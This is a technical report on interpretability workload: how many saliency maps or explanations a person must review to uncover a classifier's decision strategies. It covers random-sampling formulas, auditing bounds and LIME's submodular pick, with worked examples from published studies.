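# How many saliency maps and samples a person must review to understand a classifier

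## What one saliency map shows and why many are needed

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier scores a photograph for each class, such as "horse", "car" or "ship", and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores through many layers of simple units connected by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network on labelled photographs, adjusting the weights until the scores agree with the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and good accuracy on test photographs does not reveal it.

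A saliency map is one way to look for the rule. It gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, and software usually draws the scores as colours over the photograph. Because each map covers only one prediction, and a dataset may hold thousands or millions of photographs, a person who wants to judge the whole classifier (the reviewer) has to look at many maps. Researchers have looked for ways to reduce that number since at least 2016.

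Saliency maps of one photograph of a horse and rider illustrate both the use and the limits of a map. The photograph comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images for testing classifiers, and has a source tag, a short line of text crediting its origin, in the lower left corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed saliency maps for two classifiers that both did very well on the horse class. The map for a neural network marked the horse and the rider. The map for a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, was strongest in the corner with the tag. To check whether the tag affected the predictions, the researchers edited some images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's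 "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the data but is not a valid basis for predicting it. The map that revealed it is a local explanation, which covers one prediction. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over the whole dataset. For the Fisher vector classifier, it would also have to cover the horse photographs without a tag, which are the large majority.

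### How a saliency map is made

The simplest maps come from gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of the network's score for class $c$, $S_c(I)$, with respect to every pixel at one image $I_0$. The size of the derivative is the pixel's saliency (for a colour image, the largest value among the colour channels). A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The computation needs one backward pass through the network.

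Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, divides the output score itself among the pixels. It starts from the score $f(x)$ and works back through the layers. In its basic form, each unit's share goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores $R_d$ add up to the output:

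$$\sum_d R_d = f(x)$$

A positive $R_d$ counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. The horse maps above are of this kind.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs no access to the classifier's internals. For an image, LIME greys out random combinations of patches, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest weights in the linear model form the explanation.

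These methods measure somewhat different things and can disagree about the same photograph, but each map covers one input and one class. Simonyan and colleagues examined a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Mapping only the predicted class for every training image would require 1.2 million maps.

### Why one map cannot stand for the classifier

A single saliency map would be enough for a linear classifier. Its score is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image's pixels, and the derivative is $w_c$ at every image, so the gradient map of any photograph describes the whole model. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, a linear classifier separates one species of iris from two others by sepal width for every flower, while a non-linear classifier uses a combination of sepal width and length that changes from flower to flower. Neural networks are non-linear, so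 the derivative at one photograph describes the network's behaviour only near that photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that features that matter around one sample may not matter globally, and vice versa.

In the maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues computed for a neural network, the wheelhouse was the important part of some ships, while for others it was the sails or the bow. Relying on each of these parts is a decision strategy, a recurring way in which the classifier reaches a class. A reviewer who saw only the map of a sailing boat would not learn that the classifier also uses the wheelhouse. Averaging the maps hides the separate strategies, because the average over all the ships is brightest at the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put a ship.

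A spurious feature makes this problem worse, because a saliency map can reveal it only in samples that contain it. About one fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs carry the source tag. A reviewer who saw only a map of one of the other photographs would have no reason to suspect that tags mattered.

The number of maps a person needs depends greatly on how common the feature is. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. After seeing explanations of ten predictions, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, up from 12 before. Ten maps were enough there, but the researchers had built the dataset so that nearly every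 prediction depended on snow.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) point out that a classifier may consistently exploit a spurious feature without every map revealing it. Saliency maps are also noisy, and they mark where the important pixels are without identifying what the pixels depict. A bright corner on one map could be a tag, a patch of grass or an artefact of the method. The reviewer usually has to see a feature recur before treating it as part of the classifier's strategy, and recurrence is hard to notice when the tag moves from corner to corner. Hinns and Martens conclude that reviewing large numbers of maps by hand is infeasible, particularly when the behaviour occurs in a small fraction of the data.

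There is some direct evidence that careful people miss flaws when they review maps. The neural network that had looked sensible on the horse photograph also had a flaw. It accepted only square inputs, so the software padded the borders of other images, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to use this blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand without noticing this, and found it only later, when they had a computer group the maps by similarity. They describe having experts review maps individually as "laborious and costly" and say that it does not scale well.

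### Sparsity of analysis

In *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, a survey of interpretation methods, Dao and Lee (2020) list two open challenges for the field. The first is robust interpretation, meaning explanations that are quick to produce and free of noise. They call the second "sparsity of analysis". To validate a classifier's reasoning, they write, a person has to analyse saliency maps from many different input samples, which takes a tremendous amount of effort with a large dataset. They call for a method that recognises "a meaningful smaller subset of the whole dataset" and an account of how the samples in such subsets relate to one another.

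The two demands are separate. Suppose a method gives the reviewer five horse photographs with saliency maps, three marking a corner and two marking the rider. This meets the first demand, but the reviewer still does not know whether the three corners are instances of one strategy, or how much of the dataset each map represents. Dao and Lee state all this in a single paragraph and give no target size for the subset and no test of whether it is meaningful.

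They pointed to a solution from outside classification, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, Dao, Mishra and Lee had attached a monitor to an agent that was learning to play video games. The monitor fits a second, simpler model to the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and keeps only the game screens that this model needs to reproduce the estimates. A person can then look at these screens, called "snapshots". At the end of training, the monitor held 764 snapshots for Pong, of which 221 still had appreciable weight, and 993 for Ms. Pac-Man, of which 236 did.

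That is far fewer than the number of screens an agent sees, but Dao (2022) concedes that almost 1,000 snapshots is still too many in *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that repeats the survey's statement of the problem. Dao reduced the number by leaving the agent's actions out of the comparison between screens and by using a saliency map to mask the unimportant parts of each screen, so that screens with the same important parts merged. Depending on how strict the mask was, between 65 and 357 snapshots remained in Pong and between 124 and 414 in the game Breakout. Having fewer snapshots reduced fidelity, which is how closely the simpler model reproduced the agent's own estimates. In Breakout, the model's error rose from 0.0 with 414 snapshots to 1.82 with 124. Dao left the grouping of related snapshots as a next step, so this line of work had not yet met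 the survey's second demand.

Ribeiro and colleagues had stated much the same problem four years before the survey, in a form that is easier to work with. They argued that a single explanation is not enough to decide whether to trust a model, and that users may not have time to examine many. They represented this limited time and patience by a budget $B$, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at in order to understand the model. The task is then to choose the best $B$ samples, and their algorithm looks for explanations that together cover the important features. In their experiments with people, $B$ was six or ten. Dao and Lee ask for a small subset but leave its size open, whereas a review budget fixes the size in advance, so the question becomes which items to show.

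In machine learning, "sparsity" usually describes a set of numbers that are mostly zero. A sparse saliency map highlights few pixels, and a sparse model has few non-zero weights. Sparsity of analysis concerns how many items a person has to look at, and neither of the other properties guarantees it. If every map of the PASCAL VOC images highlighted just three pixels, there would still be 9,963 maps. LIME sets separate limits on the number of words or image patches in one explanation ($K$) and the number of explanations ($B$).

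### What sets the workload

The work in a review depends first on the number of maps or samples and the time each one takes. Published studies give a rough idea of that time. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no training in machine learning to read ten explained documents and mark the words that a text classifier should ignore. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per document. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes several steps in reading a saliency map. A person looks at the photograph and the map, judges how well the marked regions line up with the object, and then decides what the classifier is doing. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), 1,150 people studied several explained predictions and then predicted the classifier's output on new images. Each person's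 session took roughly five to eight minutes.

At 22 seconds per item, one pass through the PASCAL VOC images would take about 60 hours. The 1.2 million images used to train the network of Simonyan and colleagues would take more than 7,000 hours, or over three years of full-time work. A real review would probably take longer. The participants in both timed studies had a definite task, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar classifier does not know what they are looking for and may have to go back to earlier maps when they start to notice a pattern.

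The number of maps needed also depends on how many decision strategies the classifier uses and how rare they are. If a classifier recognised every horse in the same way, one clear map would be enough, however large the dataset. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four strategies for horses alone, two of which relied on the source tag. A reviewer needs to see at least one map from each strategy, and probably several to recognise the pattern, so the rarest strategy that matters largely determines how many maps are enough. The reviewer knows the size of the dataset from the start and can time the first few maps, but has no similar way to find out how many strategies there are or how rare the rarest one is.

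## How many randomly chosen maps are enough

The simplest way to review a classifier is to look at the saliency maps of randomly drawn samples. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how many maps a person must review this way. Random review is therefore the baseline, and a method for choosing maps is worth using only if it reveals the same strategies with fewer maps.

### The chance of missing a strategy

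Suppose that a decision strategy governs a share $p$ of the samples and that the map of every such sample shows it plainly. One randomly drawn map then misses the strategy with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independently drawn maps all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A reviewer who accepts a risk $d$ of missing the strategy needs $(1-p)^n \le d$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, gives the number of maps:

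$$n \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs, $p$ is about 0.2, so 14 random horse maps are enough to bring the risk of seeing no tag below 5%. A reviewer needs many more maps to have the same chance of seeing a rarer strategy.

| Share of samples the strategy governs | Maps for a 5% risk of missing it | Maps for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
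| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Reducing the risk of missing a strategy from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more maps, whereas finding a strategy that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. A selection method saves work by raising $p$, the strategy's share, among the samples it shows. If it could raise that share from 1% to 5%, the reviewer would need 59 maps instead of 299 at a 5% risk.

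The same formula gives an upper limit on the share $p$ of samples a faulty strategy could govern when a reviewer has looked at $n$ maps and seen nothing wrong. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and using the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$ gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 maps with nothing wrong, a plainly visible strategy could still govern up to 1% of the samples. Ten maps, as in the wolf and husky experiment, are too few for the approximation, and the exact limit is 26%.

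Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that a treatment is not shown to be harmless just because no side effects were seen. Readers should also ask how many patients were studied and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Both questions apply to saliency maps. The rule gives an upper limit on how common a strategy could be when nobody has seen it. Estimating how common a known strategy is takes a different calculation.

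### What makes the number grow

A reviewer may not notice a strategy that a map shows. Let $q$ be the recognition probability, the share of a strategy's maps in which the reviewer recognises it. The reviewer then recognises the strategy in a random map with probability $pq$, which replaces $p$ in the formula. For a strategy that governs 1% of the samples and that the reviewer recognises half the time, the number of maps needed rises from 299 to 598. Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they check a herd for disease with a test that misses some infected animals. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) collects methods for detecting a disease, all of which allow for an imperfect test.

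Replacing $p$ by $pq$ assumes that each map gives a reviewer an independent chance to notice the strategy, which is doubtful for human reviewers. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the blue border, for example, and somebody who takes it for sky on the first aeroplane map will probably do so on the fiftieth. Suppose that half of all reviewers always recognise a certain strategy and the other half never do. The average $q$ is then one half, but the risk that a randomly chosen reviewer misses the strategy never falls below 50%, however many maps they see. The formula therefore underestimates the risk of missing a strategy when the strategy itself, and not just some of its maps, is hard to recognise.

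Because single maps are noisy, seeing a strategy once is often not enough. For a strategy with a share of 1%, the binomial distribution gives 473 maps for a 95% chance of at least two sightings and 628 for at least three. If the reviewer recognises only half of the strategy's maps, a 95% chance of at least three sightings requires about 1,260 maps.

The formula also applies to only one strategy at a time. If ten strategies each govern 1% of the samples, a reviewer who looks at 299 maps has a 95% chance of seeing any particular one, but will quite often miss at least one of the ten. A 95% chance of seeing all ten requires about 528 maps.

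The number of classes adds more to the work, because a strategy usually applies to only one class. A flaw that affects 1% of the horses affects only 0.01% of a dataset with 100 equally large classes. The reviewer can draw 299 maps from each class, or 29,900 in total. Drawing from the whole dataset at once saves nothing, since the formula then gives 29,956. At ten seconds per map, less than half the time Ribeiro and colleagues' participants spent on a document, reviewing by class takes about 83 hours.

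How the reviewer draws the samples matters too. In a collection of medical scans it may be convenient to pick some patients and look at all their scans, but scans of one patient resemble each other, and ten of them are worth fewer than ten independent draws. Stevenson describes a correction called the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

in which $b$ is the number of items taken from each group and $\rho$ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With ten scans per patient and $\rho = 0.2$, $D$ is 2.8, and the 299 maps become 838.

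### The size of the dataset

The formula contains the share $p$ but not the number of samples in the dataset. It describes draws from an endless supply, or draws in which the same sample may come up twice. A reviewer who never looks at the same sample twice needs slightly fewer maps, since every clean sample they set aside raises the share of affected samples among the rest. If 8 of 800 samples follow the strategy, the probability that $n$ different samples include none of them is

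$$\frac{\binom{792}{n}}{\binom{800}{n}}$$

The probability of missing all eight falls below 5% at $n = 249$, so the reviewer must look at nearly a third of the samples to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one.

If the share stays at 1%, enlarging the dataset hardly changes the number of maps needed. It is 293 for 8,000 samples and 298 for 80,000, and it never exceeds 299. Planners of animal-disease surveys rely on the same fact. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* gives an example in which a calculator returns 313 animals when it accounts for population size and 332 when it treats the population as infinite. The report advises using the larger figure if the population size is unknown.

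Random review thus removes part of the problem that Dao and Lee described. For the training images of Simonyan and colleagues, reviewing 299 random maps at 22 seconds each takes less than two hours, whereas reviewing every map would take thousands, and software has to compute only those 299. But 299 maps are enough only for strategies that the classifier uses on at least 1% of all the images. The dataset has 1,000 classes, so a strategy confined to one class of average size applies to at most 0.1% of the images, and finding it would take at least 2,995 random maps.

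The number of maps a reviewer needs grows with the dataset when the added data brings new classes, or new kinds of samples that lead the classifier to use new strategies. It also grows when the reviewer wants to find a flaw that affects a fixed number of samples rather than a fixed share. Finding one of 8 affected samples takes 249 maps in a dataset of 800 but about 25,000 in a dataset of 80,000. For example, if a flaw puts eight patients with a rare condition at risk, adding scans of other patients increases the number of maps needed to find it.

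### Several explanations for one image

A classifier may have more than one sufficient basis for the same prediction, and a single map may not show them all, although this report has so far treated each map as a full account of one prediction. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) studied this with the neural network VGGNet and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations. These are sets of patches that, when shown alone, preserve at least 90% of the network's original confidence in the class, and that contain no smaller set that does the same.

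Trying all combinations of 49 patches would take too long, but a beam search can test a smaller number. It starts from the patches that a saliency map ranks highest, adds one patch at a time to each candidate set, and keeps only the best few sets after each step. The widest search, which kept 15 sets, found an average of 1.87 explanations per image with no patch in common, or 4.51 if two explanations could share one patch. In a photograph of a goldfinch, for instance, the classifier confidently predicted "goldfinch" from each of three quite different regions.

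The average of 1.87 may be unreliable, because the same paper's percentages imply an average nearer 1.2. It reports that 79% of the images had only one explanation when no overlap was allowed. These percentages support the claim that some images have several separate explanations, but not that the typical image does.

The number of explanations per image also depends on the network and the rules of the search. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the search on 5,000 ImageNet images and 13 networks without requiring the explanations to be distinct. The average ranged from 6.8 explanations per image for ResNet50, an older network, to 12.6 for LeViT-256, a newer one. Some networks could recognise an object from any of several small groups of patches. Others, including several of the transformers (a more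 recent kind of network), needed larger groups and combined evidence from all parts of the group.

Shitole and colleagues introduced the structured attention graph to present several explanations at once. The software picks three explanations that overlap as little as possible and places them at the top. Below each one, it shows what remains after removing one patch, with the network's new confidence, and it keeps removing patches until the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop in confidence means the removed patch was important. People who used these graphs were better at predicting the effect of covering parts of an image than people who saw one ordinary saliency map, but they needed more time per image.

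Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that the definition behind the graphs is too permissive. A set of patches only has to reach a certain confidence, even if the class is not the network's top prediction, and with a suitable threshold almost any combination of patches would qualify. They instead require a smallest set of pixels that still gives the original top label when everything else is masked. Even under this stricter rule, they found images with several explanations. For example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23 each. A third contained part of the player's shorts and no racket, and had a higher confidence of 0.25.

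A reviewer whose map of this photograph marked only the racket would have no reason to suspect the shorts. This is another way $q$ can fall below 1. If a spurious region is one of five sufficient regions and each map shows one of the five at random, then $q$ is 0.2, and a strategy with a share of 1% takes 1,497 maps to find instead of 299. Real saliency maps may mark several regions at once, so the reduction in $q$ will often be smaller. The reviewer can also offset some of it by looking at several maps of the same image, but the same total number of maps will then cover fewer images.

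### Checking explanations from outside

All these numbers assume that the reviewer can trust the maps, but an outsider may not be able to. For example, a company that screens job applications by computer might explain each decision to the applicant, and it would have a motive to make the explanations look fair. Theorists have separately studied how many decisions and explanations an outside auditor must collect to check them. Their results count queries, which are inputs for which the auditor obtains an answer. A program can process millions of queries, so these counts are not the number of maps a person must review.

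*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation at a sample $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. The local region $R_x$ is a set of inputs around $x$, and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should agree with the real classifier $f$ inside that region. A gradient map fits this form if one reads it as a linear classifier that holds in a small ball around the image. Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, gives a box-shaped region in which the prediction is nearly constant.

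The local loss is the share of data in the region on which the simple classifier is wrong:

$$L(E,f,x) = \Pr_{x'}\left[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\right]$$

Here $E$ is the explanation method and $x'$ is a random sample from the data. The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for an acceptable local loss and wants to estimate $L_\gamma$, the share of samples whose local loss is $\gamma$ or more. The estimate may be off by a relative error $\epsilon_1$ in the threshold and by $\epsilon_2$ in the share. The locality $\lambda$ is the smallest share of the data that falls into any sample's region. With $\lambda = 0.001$, every region contains at least one in a thousand samples.

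The auditor receives $n$ random samples with their predictions and explanations and has no other access to the model. The lower bound holds for tolerances below 1/48, $\gamma$ below 1/3 and mild conditions on the data. For every auditing procedure there is then a classifier and an explanation method of locality $\lambda$ for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$$

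where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. The upper bound says that there is a procedure that succeeds on every classifier and explanation method with a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. In both bounds, the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$ when the tolerances are small.

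An auditor can test an explanation only on other samples that fall into its region. The procedure behind the upper bound splits the data into two parts and checks the explanations of one part against the samples of the other. For the lower bound, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct two families of classifiers that have different values of $L_\gamma$ but look identical until enough samples land in the same region, which means at least 24 when both tolerances are 0.01.

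For a locality of one in a million, tolerances of 0.01, and $\gamma = 0.1$, the constants in the proof of the lower bound, $c_0 = 1/2592$ and $c_1 = 8$, give about 12,800 samples. With fewer than that, no procedure is reliable for every classifier. The upper bound, for a 95% chance of success, is about 180 trillion samples. The two bounds depend on locality in nearly the same way, but the true requirement for this case could lie anywhere between them.

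For inputs with many features, even the lower bound becomes impractically large. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three concentric spheres of nearly equal size in $d$ dimensions, where the middle sphere is one class and the other two are the other class. In a large ball around a point on the outer sphere, the spheres curve too much for a linear explanation to separate the classes well, while a small ball contains almost none of the data. They prove that either the explanation's local loss is at least 1/6 or its region holds at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 30 features, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a photograph, that fraction is about one in 70 trillion, and an explanation method with that locality would raise the lower bound above 200 billion samples.

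The spheres are an artificial example, and the lower bound concerns the worst classifier, not a typical one. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg find it plausible that a saliency map is so specific to its photograph that the linear classifier it implies would fail on almost any other, but they did not measure the locality of maps in use. They conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot verify them, and that an effective auditor needs access to the model.

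The later paper *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) also supports the negative result. It gives upper and lower bounds on the number of labelled samples needed to estimate the average label in a neighbourhood around each point, which is what an auditor of anchors has to do. The bounds differ only by logarithmic factors. They depend on how many points one can find such that none lies in another's neighbourhood and either their labels are hard to predict or each has a neighbour with the opposite label. Many small, separate regions make this number large. If one neighbourhood covers all the data, a small sample is enough, however complicated the classifier. Knowing the classifier completely does not always help, because the averages also depend on where the data lie.

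Sample sizes that come with a guarantee can also be too large to use in practice. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) presents a method that explains a whole classifier by choosing its own queries, with a guaranteed limit on how far its explanation falls short of the best possible one. The experiments used one hundredth of the samples that the analysis requires.

Far smaller numbers can be enough if the auditor asks a narrower question, chooses the queries and can trust the answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's gender. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs get different predictions, the number of pairs needed follows the same formula as the number of random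 maps, with $\epsilon$ in place of $p$.

Some kinds of explanation help more than others. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the provider returns a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets the opposite prediction. The step from the original input to the counterfactual is parallel to the classifier's weights, so the auditor only has to check whether the feature being audited changed. Anchors give no improvement in the worst case, but typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half on an income dataset.

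For decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation. If the feature being audited is not on the path, the auditor changes another value so that the next query follows a different branch. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but audits took far fewer queries on average over 1,000 runs. On the income data, a tree with 188 nodes took 11 queries, compared with 248 for random testing. The largest tree for credit defaults took 54 queries, compared with 905. On the forest cover data, random testing needed only 9 to 17 queries, so using explanations could not save many.

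These savings are consistent with the bounds of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, which apply to an auditor who cannot choose the samples and must judge whether the explanations are accurate. Yadav and colleagues assume a truthful provider, but they also consider an untruthful one. If the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect it. If only the explanations may be false, the auditor can check an anchor by sampling inputs from its region, but estimating the anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. Random testing needs only 299 pairs, and no explanations, to find a sensitivity that affects 1% of pairs, so Yadav and colleagues recommend it when the provider is likely to lie.

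## Choosing a fixed number of explanations that cover the model's reasons

If nine out of ten saliency maps mark the same object, a reviewer who draws samples at random will spend most of the review budget on a strategy they already know. A computer can instead compute and compare the maps in advance, then show the reviewer only those that add something new. Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick algorithm uses this approach to fill a review budget of $B$ samples.

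### How submodular pick works

Submodular pick first runs LIME on all $n$ samples and collects the results in a matrix $W$, with a row for each sample and a column for each feature. For a text classifier, the features are words. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of sample $i$, or zero if that explanation does not include the feature. Because LIME limits each explanation to $K$ features, most entries are zero.

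The algorithm then gives each feature a global importance, which for text is the square root of its column sum:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

A feature that matters in many explanations gets a high importance score, but the square root narrows the gap between common and rare features. If two words have equal weights but one appears in a hundred times as many explanations, its score is only ten times as high.

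The coverage of a set of samples $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}_{[\exists i\in V:\,W_{ij}>0]}\; I_j$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if some explanation in $V$ contains feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, so showing the same feature twice does not increase coverage. Coverage here refers to features, but some later methods use the word for the share of samples that the chosen explanations account for.

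Finding the $B$ samples with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Submodular pick therefore uses greedy selection. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the sample that raises coverage most, until it has $B$ samples.

In an example with ten saliency maps, four show the object and snow, two show the object and a collar, three show only the object, and one shows only a caption tag. If every weight is 1, the column sums are 9 for the object, 4 for snow, 2 for the collar and 1 for the tag. The importances are the square roots of these sums, which are 3, 2, 1.41 and 1. They add up to 7.41.

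| Pick | Features on the map | Gain | Total coverage | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object, snow | 5.00 | 5.00 | 67% |
| 2 | Object, collar | 1.41 | 6.41 | 87% |
| 3 | Caption tag | 1.00 | 7.41 | 100% |

The map with the collar would have added 4.41 as the first pick, but it adds only 1.41 as the second because the reviewer has already seen the object. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular. Adding a sample to a set never gains more than adding the same sample to a subset of that set.

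Diminishing returns also guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Suppose that the best set of $B$ samples has coverage $c^*$ and that the greedy set has not reached it yet. Adding all $B$ samples of the best set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least $1/B$ of it by itself. The greedy step gains at least as much as that sample would, so it also closes at least $1/B$ of the gap. After $B$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of $c^*$, which is always less than $1/e$. For a budget of five, the guarantee rises to about 67%.

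Greedy selection can fall short of the best set. Suppose three maps show features 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 6, respectively. The algorithm picks the second map first because it shows the most features and each of them appears in two maps. Adding either of the others raises coverage to 6.66, but the first and third maps together show all six features and reach 7.66.

### What happens to a rare strategy

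In the example with ten maps, a reviewer who uses submodular pick with a budget of two never sees the caption tag, because the tag has the lowest importance. The greedy shortcut doesn't cause this, since the two maps it chooses are the best possible pair. For this one strategy, submodular pick does worse than random review, which has a 20% chance of showing the tag with the same budget. With a budget of three, submodular pick is certain to show the tag, while random review has a 30% chance.

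The advantage can be much greater in a large dataset. Suppose there are 10,000 maps with the same four features, and the tag appears on 1% of them. The tag is still the third pick, whereas random review needs 299 maps for a 95% chance of showing it. A rare strategy appears only after the picks that add more coverage, so its position depends on the number of other features as well as its rarity. A real text classifier may use thousands of words, and a rare strategy can then appear long after any reviewer's budget runs out.

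The algorithm also prefers explanations with many features, so it picks a map with two unimportant features of importance 1 each before a map that shows only the tag. The selected maps can therefore miss a classifier's reliance on a single spurious feature in a few samples, even when the coverage score is high. In the example, they can score 87% and still miss the only flaw.

### Trials against random selection

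Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with random selection in three experiments, all on text. (They put together the ten photographs for the husky and wolf experiment themselves, so it did not test the pick.)

In the first experiment, a program simulated the user. The researchers took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs and added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could learn to rely on it. In the test data, it appeared equally often in both classes, so it was useless for prediction. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user looked at $B$ explanations, marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the classifier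 with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features.

Across 800 runs, the simulated user found the better classifier more often with picked explanations than with random ones, and the difference was largest when $B$ was small. But the flaws were common, and a feature that appears in 10% of samples has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of 29 random samples, so random selection soon catches up. The simulated user also recognised every artificial feature it saw, which a person might not.

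In the second experiment, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The original classifier relied partly on words from message headers and the names of frequent posters. The researchers had removed many of these words from the other classifier's training data. The original was more accurate on newsgroup test data (94.0% against 88.6%), but the other was the better choice because it was more accurate on web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%).

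Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six highlighted words per document. Each combination of explanation method and selection method had 100 workers. In every condition, most workers chose the better classifier, and submodular pick greatly improved their choices compared with random selection. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the selection of explanations affects people's judgement, although it comes from one pair of classifiers with a flaw that was easy to recognise once a worker saw the words.

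In the third experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words to remove, which took about 22 seconds per document. Ten workers each saw ten documents with ten highlighted words per document. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. They then showed each retrained classifier to five new workers and retrained it again for each of them. Repeating this step once more produced 250 classifiers. Over the three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words per path with submodular pick and 157 with random selection.

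The number of words differs partly because submodular pick avoids repeating words and so gives workers more different words to judge. Accuracy on the religion web pages, which the workers never saw, is better evidence. It rose with both methods, but more with submodular pick. The workers also largely agreed with one another. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

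### Why images are harder

These trials worked because a word is the same feature in every document. The word "Posting" has one column in $W$, so the algorithm can count how many explanations contain it. LIME explains an image through patches, but the seventeenth patch of one photograph is unrelated to the seventeenth patch of another. If every patch gets its own column, no two explanations share a feature, and submodular pick selects the images with the most patches or the most heavily weighted ones.

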